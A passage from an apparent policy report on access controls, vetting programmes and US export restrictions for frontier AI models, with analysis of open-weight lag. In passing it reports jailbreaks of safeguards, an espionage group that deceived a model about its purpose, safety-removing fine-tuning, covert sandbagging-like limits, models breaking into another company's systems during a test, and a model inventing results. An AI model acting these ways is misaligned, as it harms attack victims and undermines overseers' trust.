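The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output for restricted tasks. When a classifier finds one, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic blocks a few kinds of request outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A redirected user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, so v in the earlier formula is small for an easy question and large for one that only the stronger model can answer.

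Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Someone who gets only slightly past the classifier that blocks these requests reaches material that is still harmless, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

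Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology queries blocked, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes the many people who never ask about biology or security. The share was therefore far higher for biologists. The company's reason for the block was that dangerous and useful biology often look alike. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

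An update in August cut redirected biology requests by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic loosened its security filters in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% improvement in one place as a drop in false positives and in another as a drop in interventions per session, which are different measures. Part of the drop came from a rule change that now lets users search for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Fable 5.1 still passed three kinds of work to weaker models: writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), and scanning compiled programs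 for flaws.

In all these cases the user can tell that something was blocked, but Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic retreated from these limits within about a day, after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit is worse for a legitimate user than an open refusal, because the user may trust a bad answer and has no reason to try another model.

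### Anthropic's programme for security work

People whose work the security filters block can apply for looser ones. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, set three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
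| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three include Mythos 5.2. No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration number and attest that it uses certain security measures, such as replacing its access keys every week. For Red Team Access, it must also attest that it runs background checks on its staff and controls their devices.

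The upper tiers require evidence of past work too. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and proof of a recent job. A firm set up last month would probably have to wait, however skilled its testers, unless they found and reported a flaw in the firm's name. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access.

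Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and need to do things the Red Team tier would block.

Unlike the limits on cold tablets, the caps restrict the number of people rather than each person's use, which makes sense if the main worry is a dishonest employee or a stolen account. If an organisation exceeds its cap in the developer console, Anthropic withdraws the looser safeguards from all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

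Approval lets an organisation work on its own systems and independently look for and report flaws, but not do work for clients. A security firm needs a second approval for each service it offers to clients, and its staff must review everything before the client sees it. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers query the model directly. Like the closed system for controlled medicines, these rules keep the product among parties the supplier has checked.

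Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. The exemption covers internal use only. For Fable 5, Anthropic said it would log every time staff looked at the data and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Amazon's Bedrock platform can't yet support the human review of safety alerts that the programme normally requires, so the only Bedrock customers who can join are those exempt from retention.

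Anthropic is also introducing a system in which large customers store the data themselves and, by default, their own staff do any human review. This should catch a rogue employee. It would be less effective if the customer itself were misusing the model, although the automated checks would still run.

An applicant who is refused access can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company, whereas an American whom the FBI wrongly stops from buying a gun can challenge the decision and then sue. Anthropic also warns that the safeguards will still block some permitted work after approval.

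### OpenAI's programme and access for biologists

OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber and now part of its Daybreak products. Adults can apply as individuals for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. The company also reserves some models for these customers. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

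Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in the access they give individuals. Anthropic's lowest tier loosens the safeguards on the company's newest model. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, so an independent researcher gets looser safeguards only on certain older models.

OpenAI also says less about what it requires. It considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, as well as their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI therefore weighs the benefit of admitting someone, which is not part of a background check at a gun shop. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users get the looser safeguards only after switching them on, which makes accidental use less likely.

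Since 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's trusted cyber access program have also had to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An initial identity check can't stop a thief from later taking over a member's account, and the key is meant to prevent that kind of diversion. Licensing gun owners likewise doesn't stop their guns from being stolen later, a risk that safe storage rules reduce.

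Biology programmes are newer and narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations whose research fits their institutional mission. Each must name someone to watch for misuse by insiders and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects any. European sellers of explosives precursors have the same deadline, but they report to the authorities. OpenAI can suspend an organisation at its sole discretion, without a refund. A separate scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, one of OpenAI's most capable models for biology.

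Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in August, when other biologists and chemists were still limited to the weaker Opus models.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a much smaller group of about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it did not release to the public. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find flaws in their own software. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

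Anthropic chose partners largely by how much harm an attack on them would do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out small organisations with weak defences. The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the 200 partners would be 0.1% of the total.

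Anthropic also meant the restriction to be temporary. It expected many rivals to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is based on capability, but developers can't look it up and have to ask the government whether a model is over it.

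The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

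The order states that its provisions on the framework do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models. But it did not change the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports, and the department used them ten days later.

### The shutdown in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the plan several times and heard no objection. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, though much of it comes from unnamed people on both sides.

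On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Anthropic's side, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

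A Commerce Department letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners working in the United States, among them Anthropic's own staff. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction.

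Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the order did not bar them from using the models.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them among the country's largest, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The new letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and delaying the full public launch.

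The department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after what Lutnick called an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models, staff to help with tests, and computing power. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

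It came back with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

### Competing explanations

The technique that Amazon reported got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the June order couldn't apply to. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

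For this behaviour, then, s·r in the earlier formula was close to 1 and the order prevented almost nothing. Anthropic had a stake in this assessment, but it showed Amazon's report to the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who told Axios much the same and said Amazon's researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Still, a bypass that has revealed something harmless may later reveal something worse, and officials had to decide within hours.

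Officials also disagreed with Anthropic about its conduct. One told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when asked.

Others doubt that the bypass was the main reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report rested on one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists two more theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a dispute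 over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also raises the possibility of political motives.

The terms of the order fit a fear of foreign spies better than a fear of jailbreaks, since an American criminal who used Amazon's technique would have broken no rule in the letter. But the department lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique, which suggests that jailbreaks were the concern. Both worries may have played a part, but outsiders can't say how much each mattered because the letter is unpublished.

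Hoefer thinks the more important question is which test the government was applying. Under one test, it would restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. This test turns the second premise of the argument from precedent into a rule. Under the other, it would restrict any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is on the market. This broader test is much easier to administer, because officials don't have to keep track of every rival model, but it could cover nearly every advanced model.

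The best argument for restricting access to a model is that nobody can take a capability back after it has spread. This applies more strongly to open-weight models than to Fable, whose users receive answers and not the model itself. Rivals can still train their own models on those answers, though Anthropic has since made this harder.

### Allies, customers and security researchers

The order was the first US export control applied to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it, according to the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser, who argue that such controls can't stop the technology from spreading. The 2025 rule on model weights never took effect. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order. Moussouris objected that defenders need AI models to do exactly what Amazon had reported.

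Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task, usually with no claim under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally.

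CEPA says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the order, since CEPA also notes that Chinese models are cheaper. Froman notes that these customers have no ideal choice, because the alternatives are somewhat less capable than the best American models and carry their own risks.

### Rules since June

No published rule has replaced the June letter. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. In September Anthropic could offer Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations while it discussed wider access with officials. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the government a say over who gets their most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the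 result a de facto licensing regime, as Conner did in October.

Officially, companies still take part voluntarily. But they have all seen how quickly the Commerce Department can act against a company that resists, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would not defy the White House.

Such a regime lacks the deadlines, specific grounds for refusal and review by a judge that came with the Commerce Department's list in the 1990s. Hoefer notes that the government already tests frontier models before release but has published nothing showing which results lead to which restrictions.

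Congress could supply the missing rules. The country had no comprehensive federal law on AI when Froman wrote in June. According to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties circulated a discussion draft that month that would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state laws. New York and California already have laws on frontier models. Anthropic also wants a statute. It says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts, and that the June order met neither condition.

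### Results so far

The best evidence of benefit comes from Glasswing, whose first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about two months, or roughly 200 each. This shows that giving defenders access was valuable, but not that excluding everyone else was, because a public release would have let those partners and others find the same flaws. The restriction's benefit lies in preventing attacks by the people it excluded, and nobody has counted how many attacks they would have made.

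Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws its models find. If rivals catch up within a year, the value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then. The total of 10,000 covers all flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Weaker models might also have found some of them, as they did the flaws in Amazon's report.

The companies report that biology blocks fell by 85% and security interventions by 60%, but they don't publish what share of the remaining blocks stop harmless requests or what the people making those requests lose. These figures also don't count users who give up on Fable and go to another company.

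The only public information on waiting times is Anthropic's targets. Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand, but Anthropic doesn't say how much longer. Neither company has published how many people applied, how many it refused, or how many refusals were mistakes, all of which the FBI publishes for gun background checks.

The best-documented misuse happened before these programmes took their present form. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and stealing passwords. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented some results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

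The group had persuaded the model that it was helping with defensive security tests. A filter that relies on users' stated purpose can fail in this way, so checking their identity is a reasonable response. Identity checks may not stop a government that can set up a real company with real employees. Anthropic caught this group through its own monitoring.

Trusted access also has no effect on what happens inside AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test with reduced safeguards. Checks on customers could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

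No study has measured whether any of these restrictions reduced attacks. Even if the June shutdown did, the reduction would probably be undetectable, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, other models remained available, and victims often discover an intrusion months later. The shutdown would otherwise have been a chance to measure an effect, because it removed a large supply on a known date, as happened with methamphetamine precursors in 1995.

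Testing the vetting directly would be easier. GAO tested gun dealers using counterfeit driving licences, and someone could run a similar test by inventing a security firm, applying for each tier and recording how far the firm got. This would give a first estimate of b, the share of misusers that the checks block, at least for those who pose as defenders.

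## How far AI models resemble the four goods

The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that AI models resemble the older goods in the respects that made controls on those goods work or fail. Judging by the earlier regimes, eight properties mattered most.

| Property | Precursors | Controlled medicines | Firearms | Cryptography | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
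| Free to copy | No | No | No, apart from design files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supplier sees each use | Only the sale | Only the prescription | Only the sale | No | Yes | No |
| Access can be revoked | Not after the sale | At the next refill | Yes, if police can find the gun | No | Within hours | No |
| Supply | A few factories, many shops | A few licensed factories, plus the illegal market | Many makers, sellers and existing guns | Hundreds of products | A few companies | A few developers, unlimited copies |
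| Legitimate users | Millions for cold tablets, few private buyers for strong peroxide | Millions | Millions in the US | Eventually almost everyone online | Hundreds of millions | Many companies, researchers and governments |
| Protects against its own misuse | No | Some do, such as buprenorphine | Disputed | No | Yes, in cybersecurity | Yes, in cybersecurity |
| Wait for a substitute | 4 to 18 months in 1995 | About a month in 2010 | None | None | Roughly 4 to 7 months for hacking skills | None, since copies remain |
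| Harm | Frequent and small (methamphetamine) or rare and large (bombs) | Frequent, one person at a time | Frequent, mostly one or a few people | Mostly secret | Frequent cyberattacks, perhaps a rare catastrophe | The same |

Hosted and open-weight models have opposite entries in the first three rows, so a claim about "controlling AI" may hold for only one of them.

### Copying, monitoring and withdrawal

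Cryptography is the best precedent for open-weight models, since nobody can monitor or recall a published copy of either. A published model's safeguards are also unreliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes.

But a large model needs much more hardware than a cipher, which runs on any computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as ninety laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model would have to own or rent that hardware. Gomes proposes controlling the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running. Regulators would then be controlling physical goods again, though chips already in use would be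 a gap. Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

Of the four goods, controlled medicines most resemble hosted models. In both cases, the supplier keeps the stock, checks customers and can refuse to supply them again. An AI company can also monitor how its model is used, which a pharmacist cannot do once the tablets are sold.

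Hosting is less of an advantage when customers can train the model further on their own examples, a service many companies sell. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which training a hosted OpenAI model on ten malicious examples, for less than $0.20, undermined its safeguards. The host can at least inspect customers' examples, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

### Suppliers, users and defenders

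The supply of frontier models is about as concentrated as the supply of methamphetamine precursors was in 1995, when the closure of two companies removed more than half of the precursor supply. Gomes estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has 15%. A government that can restrict one company's model can therefore restrict a large share of the supply at once. As in 1995, the effect lasts only until new suppliers enter the market.

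The number of legitimate users a restriction affects depends on what it removes. The June order removed whole models from all their users, so it resembled the limits on cold tablets. A filter that blocks only the writing of exploits is more like the European rule on hydrogen peroxide, which still allows weak solutions to be sold. Few people outside the security industry need a working exploit. But a laboratory can measure the strength of peroxide, while a classifier can only estimate where an ordinary bug report ends and an exploit begins.

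AI models help defend against attacks by AI, whereas peroxide is no defence against a bomb. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2025 a Google agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the program's developers could fix it before anyone exploited it.

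Buprenorphine is the best precedent for this property, because a rule that keeps doctors from prescribing it can add to the deaths that drug control is meant to prevent. Likewise, the loss from denying a defender access to an AI model is greater than v in the earlier formula, because it also raises h, the harm from each attack, for everyone that defender would have protected.

The resemblance is probably weaker in biology. A company can sometimes patch a program within days, but a vaccine takes months to develop, test and produce, so wider access to the same model may help an attacker well before it helps anyone else.

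### Frequent harm and rare harm

Cyberattacks happen often enough to be counted, so opioids and guns are the better precedents for them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), an AI researcher writes that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with the wave of critical flaws disclosed in "Black October". Lambert also takes a news report of strain among the specialists who respond to cyberattacks as a sign that the system was working.

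A biological attack would be rare but could kill a very large number of people, so the rules on explosives precursors are the better precedent, though their effects are hard to measure. Suppose that releasing some capability to everyone adds a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. A restriction that delays the release by six months then saves 5,000 lives on average. But in 199 cases out of 200, there would have been no attack in those six months anyway, so the record would look the same as if the restriction had been unnecessary.

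### The case that model controls repeat the cryptography controls

Several other writers share Weeraman's comparison of the June order with the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cryptography controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and free software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. In ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, a security practitioner likens the alarm over frontier models to the alarm over PGP and notes that the attempt to keep strong encryption inside the country failed. *The crypto wars are back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, argues that the capability spreads despite the restriction, which binds law-abiding people first.

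Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reach a similar conclusion from American controls on AI chips. They write that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

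These figures don't show that the controls caused the change. The Chinese models were also much cheaper, and people who use OpenRouter have already chosen to compare models. We also don't know how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with all the chips they wanted.

The best objection to comparing AI models with cryptography is that nobody outside the company has a hosted model's weights. Corgea concedes this, calling a hosted model "a served product with a real chokepoint" and a restriction on it more enforceable than earlier controls. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* notes that users abroad gain access to the capability without possessing the technology. Lawfare explains that a control on the weights alone would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff,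 including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Hoefer adds that export law developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, so it fits poorly with a service that anyone can call at any time.

People who favour the comparison can answer that a Chinese company doesn't have to steal the file to match Claude, just as Brokat didn't have to steal an American product to sell strong encryption to German banks. James Lewis of CEPA counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities at or near the American level, and says China has announced two or three programmes that find flaws about as well as Mythos. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the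 agencies no longer think it possible to keep these abilities away from malicious users.

This is a good answer, but it shifts the argument from copying to speed. In the 1990s the foreign products were already on sale, whereas matching a new AI model takes months, and a restriction can do some good in the meantime.

Where AI models do resemble cryptography, the precedent is worse for model controls than its reputation as a failure suggests. The cryptography rules slowed ordinary use, which was part of what officials wanted, but did little to stop determined criminals. Officials who restrict AI models want the opposite, which is to stop determined misusers while the public keeps using the models.

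From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that CoCom broadly succeeded over 45 years, although smugglers got many computers through and the United States was the only one of its 17 members to control re-exports. Soviet agencies sometimes bid against one another for the same smuggled computer.

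CoCom's members included the leading computer makers. The Soviet Union had little access to foreign engineers and no computer industry that could compete abroad, whereas China has a large export market and recruits specialists from abroad. Each computer also had to physically cross a border. CoCom is therefore a better precedent for controls on chips than on models.

### The case that a hosted model is like medicine behind a counter

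On the other reading, the important fact is that the supplier keeps the good and monitors its use. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* applies this reasoning to export law. It argues that the company hosting a model should count as the exporter when the model produces restricted technical information for a foreign user, because the company decides who can use the model and which safeguards apply.

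A pharmacist, however, meets the customer and knows which products are restricted. Just Security points out that AI users can fake their location and identity, and that an expert can need hours to work out whether a piece of technical information falls under export law. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions and no jailbreaks. Each model gave probably restricted information about weapons or other military equipment in at least one of the categories tested. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the information was right.

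Someone misusing AI models can also split a task into harmless-looking pieces and send them to several companies, much as illicit drug makers sent people to buy ingredients from several pharmacies.

Supporters of the pharmacy comparison can reply that imperfect monitoring is far better than none, since Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage group by monitoring its own service. This is a good reason to host models, but also a reason not to make their filters too strict. Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors, and cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes is mainly concerned with limits on open-weight models, but a provider also loses the ability to monitor a criminal who switches to a private copy of an open model after a hosted one refuses a request.

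The pharmacy comparison fits a new capability at first, when it is available only on one company's servers. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, the cryptography comparison fits better.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the gap in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models on exploits, scoring 32% and never running code of the attacker's choice. In the simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

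At that point the substitute was clearly inferior, so r was below 1. But the closed models ran without their safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. People without trusted access get the closed models with their filters on, so Kimi K3 may already have been more useful to them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber or biology tasks it was set.

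Moonshot launched a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released its weights in November. The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then described tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June, so an open-weight equivalent, at least on these tests, arrived about five months later.

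The closed models had improved by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it.

### Estimates of the lag

AISI published its first estimate of the lag between open and closed models in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI finds the oldest closed model that does about as well as the new open one and counts the months between their releases. Epoch AI makes similar comparisons, including Barry's on cyber skills, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

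| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI considers its result for long attacks the weaker of the two because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Its December results suggest that the lag has stayed roughly the same.

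Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with the older Claude models that AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

The lag is a reasonable estimate of how long a restriction on a hosted model can keep a capability from becoming widely available. The estimate could be too long if somebody steals the weights or a rival hosted model with weak safeguards arrives first, or too short if the company holds the model back before giving outsiders access. The restriction might also change the lag. Rivals can train on a hosted model's answers, so having fewer customers could slow imitation, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial speeds rivals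 up. Nobody has measured either effect.

### What six or twelve months can buy

Suppose a new model can find 12,000 serious flaws that earlier models miss, and defenders who have it can fix 1,000 a month. Attackers with an equally good model do $100 million of harm a month while all the flaws are open, and proportionally less as defenders fix them.

If everyone gets the model at once, the harm falls steadily from $100 million a month to zero over a year, for a total of $600 million. If a restriction keeps the model from attackers for six months while defenders repair flaws at full speed, 6,000 flaws are left when it ends. The harm then falls steadily from $50 million a month to zero over six months, for a total of $150 million. The table gives the total harm in each case, assuming that repairs run at full speed once the restriction ends.

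| Length of restriction | Repairs at full speed meanwhile | Repairs at half speed | No repairs until it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| 6 months | $150 million | $338 million | $600 million |
| 12 months | $0 | $150 million | $600 million |

If repairs proceed at full speed, the first six months of the restriction prevent $450 million of harm and the next six only $150 million. If the restriction lasts four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, $267 million of harm still occurs.

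If defenders don't use the time a restriction gives them, the same $600 million of harm happens later. This is the Stimson Center's main objection to restricting access. It argues that governments and companies are putting money and attention into limiting access to models while neglecting repairs, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

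The half-speed column covers a restriction that also shuts out many defenders. Six months of it still prevents $262 million of harm, but the example leaves out the losses to all the other excluded users, which could easily be larger.

It also assumes that a flaw is harmless once somebody has fixed it, but a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. Finding and fixing flaws is therefore partly wasted effort unless the updates reach users quickly. New software also brings new flaws, so the number left to fix may never reach zero.

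### Satellite navigation

A restriction can become ineffective sooner if it gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski's example is GPS, which resembles a hosted model more closely than any of the four goods does, because users receive a signal while the owner keeps the satellites and can deny the service. They argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, but the European Union still approved Galileo two years later. Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises about AI would be even less convincing, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

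Duplication also weakened the original control, because an enemy cut off from GPS can now use another satellite navigation system. If allies fund their own AI models, American restrictions will likewise cover a smaller share of the models available to someone who wants to misuse one.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see this happening already. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and a Japanese laboratory promoted one as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to American policy. That may be true of the marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to train, so the order can't have been the reason Z.ai built it.

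Few countries could build a true equivalent of Galileo for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China have about 90% of the necessary computing power. Most governments that want independence will start from somebody else's open weights, as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have done with Alibaba's Qwen. This takes far less time than launching satellites, and a country can keep the copy it has whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But a country that uses Qwen would still depend on China for new versions, which Woodward and Rogoyski warn Beijing could restrict.

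A three-week shutdown seems unlikely to set off that kind of spending. Europe put up with a deliberately degraded signal for about ten years before it approved Galileo, which didn't begin service until 2016.
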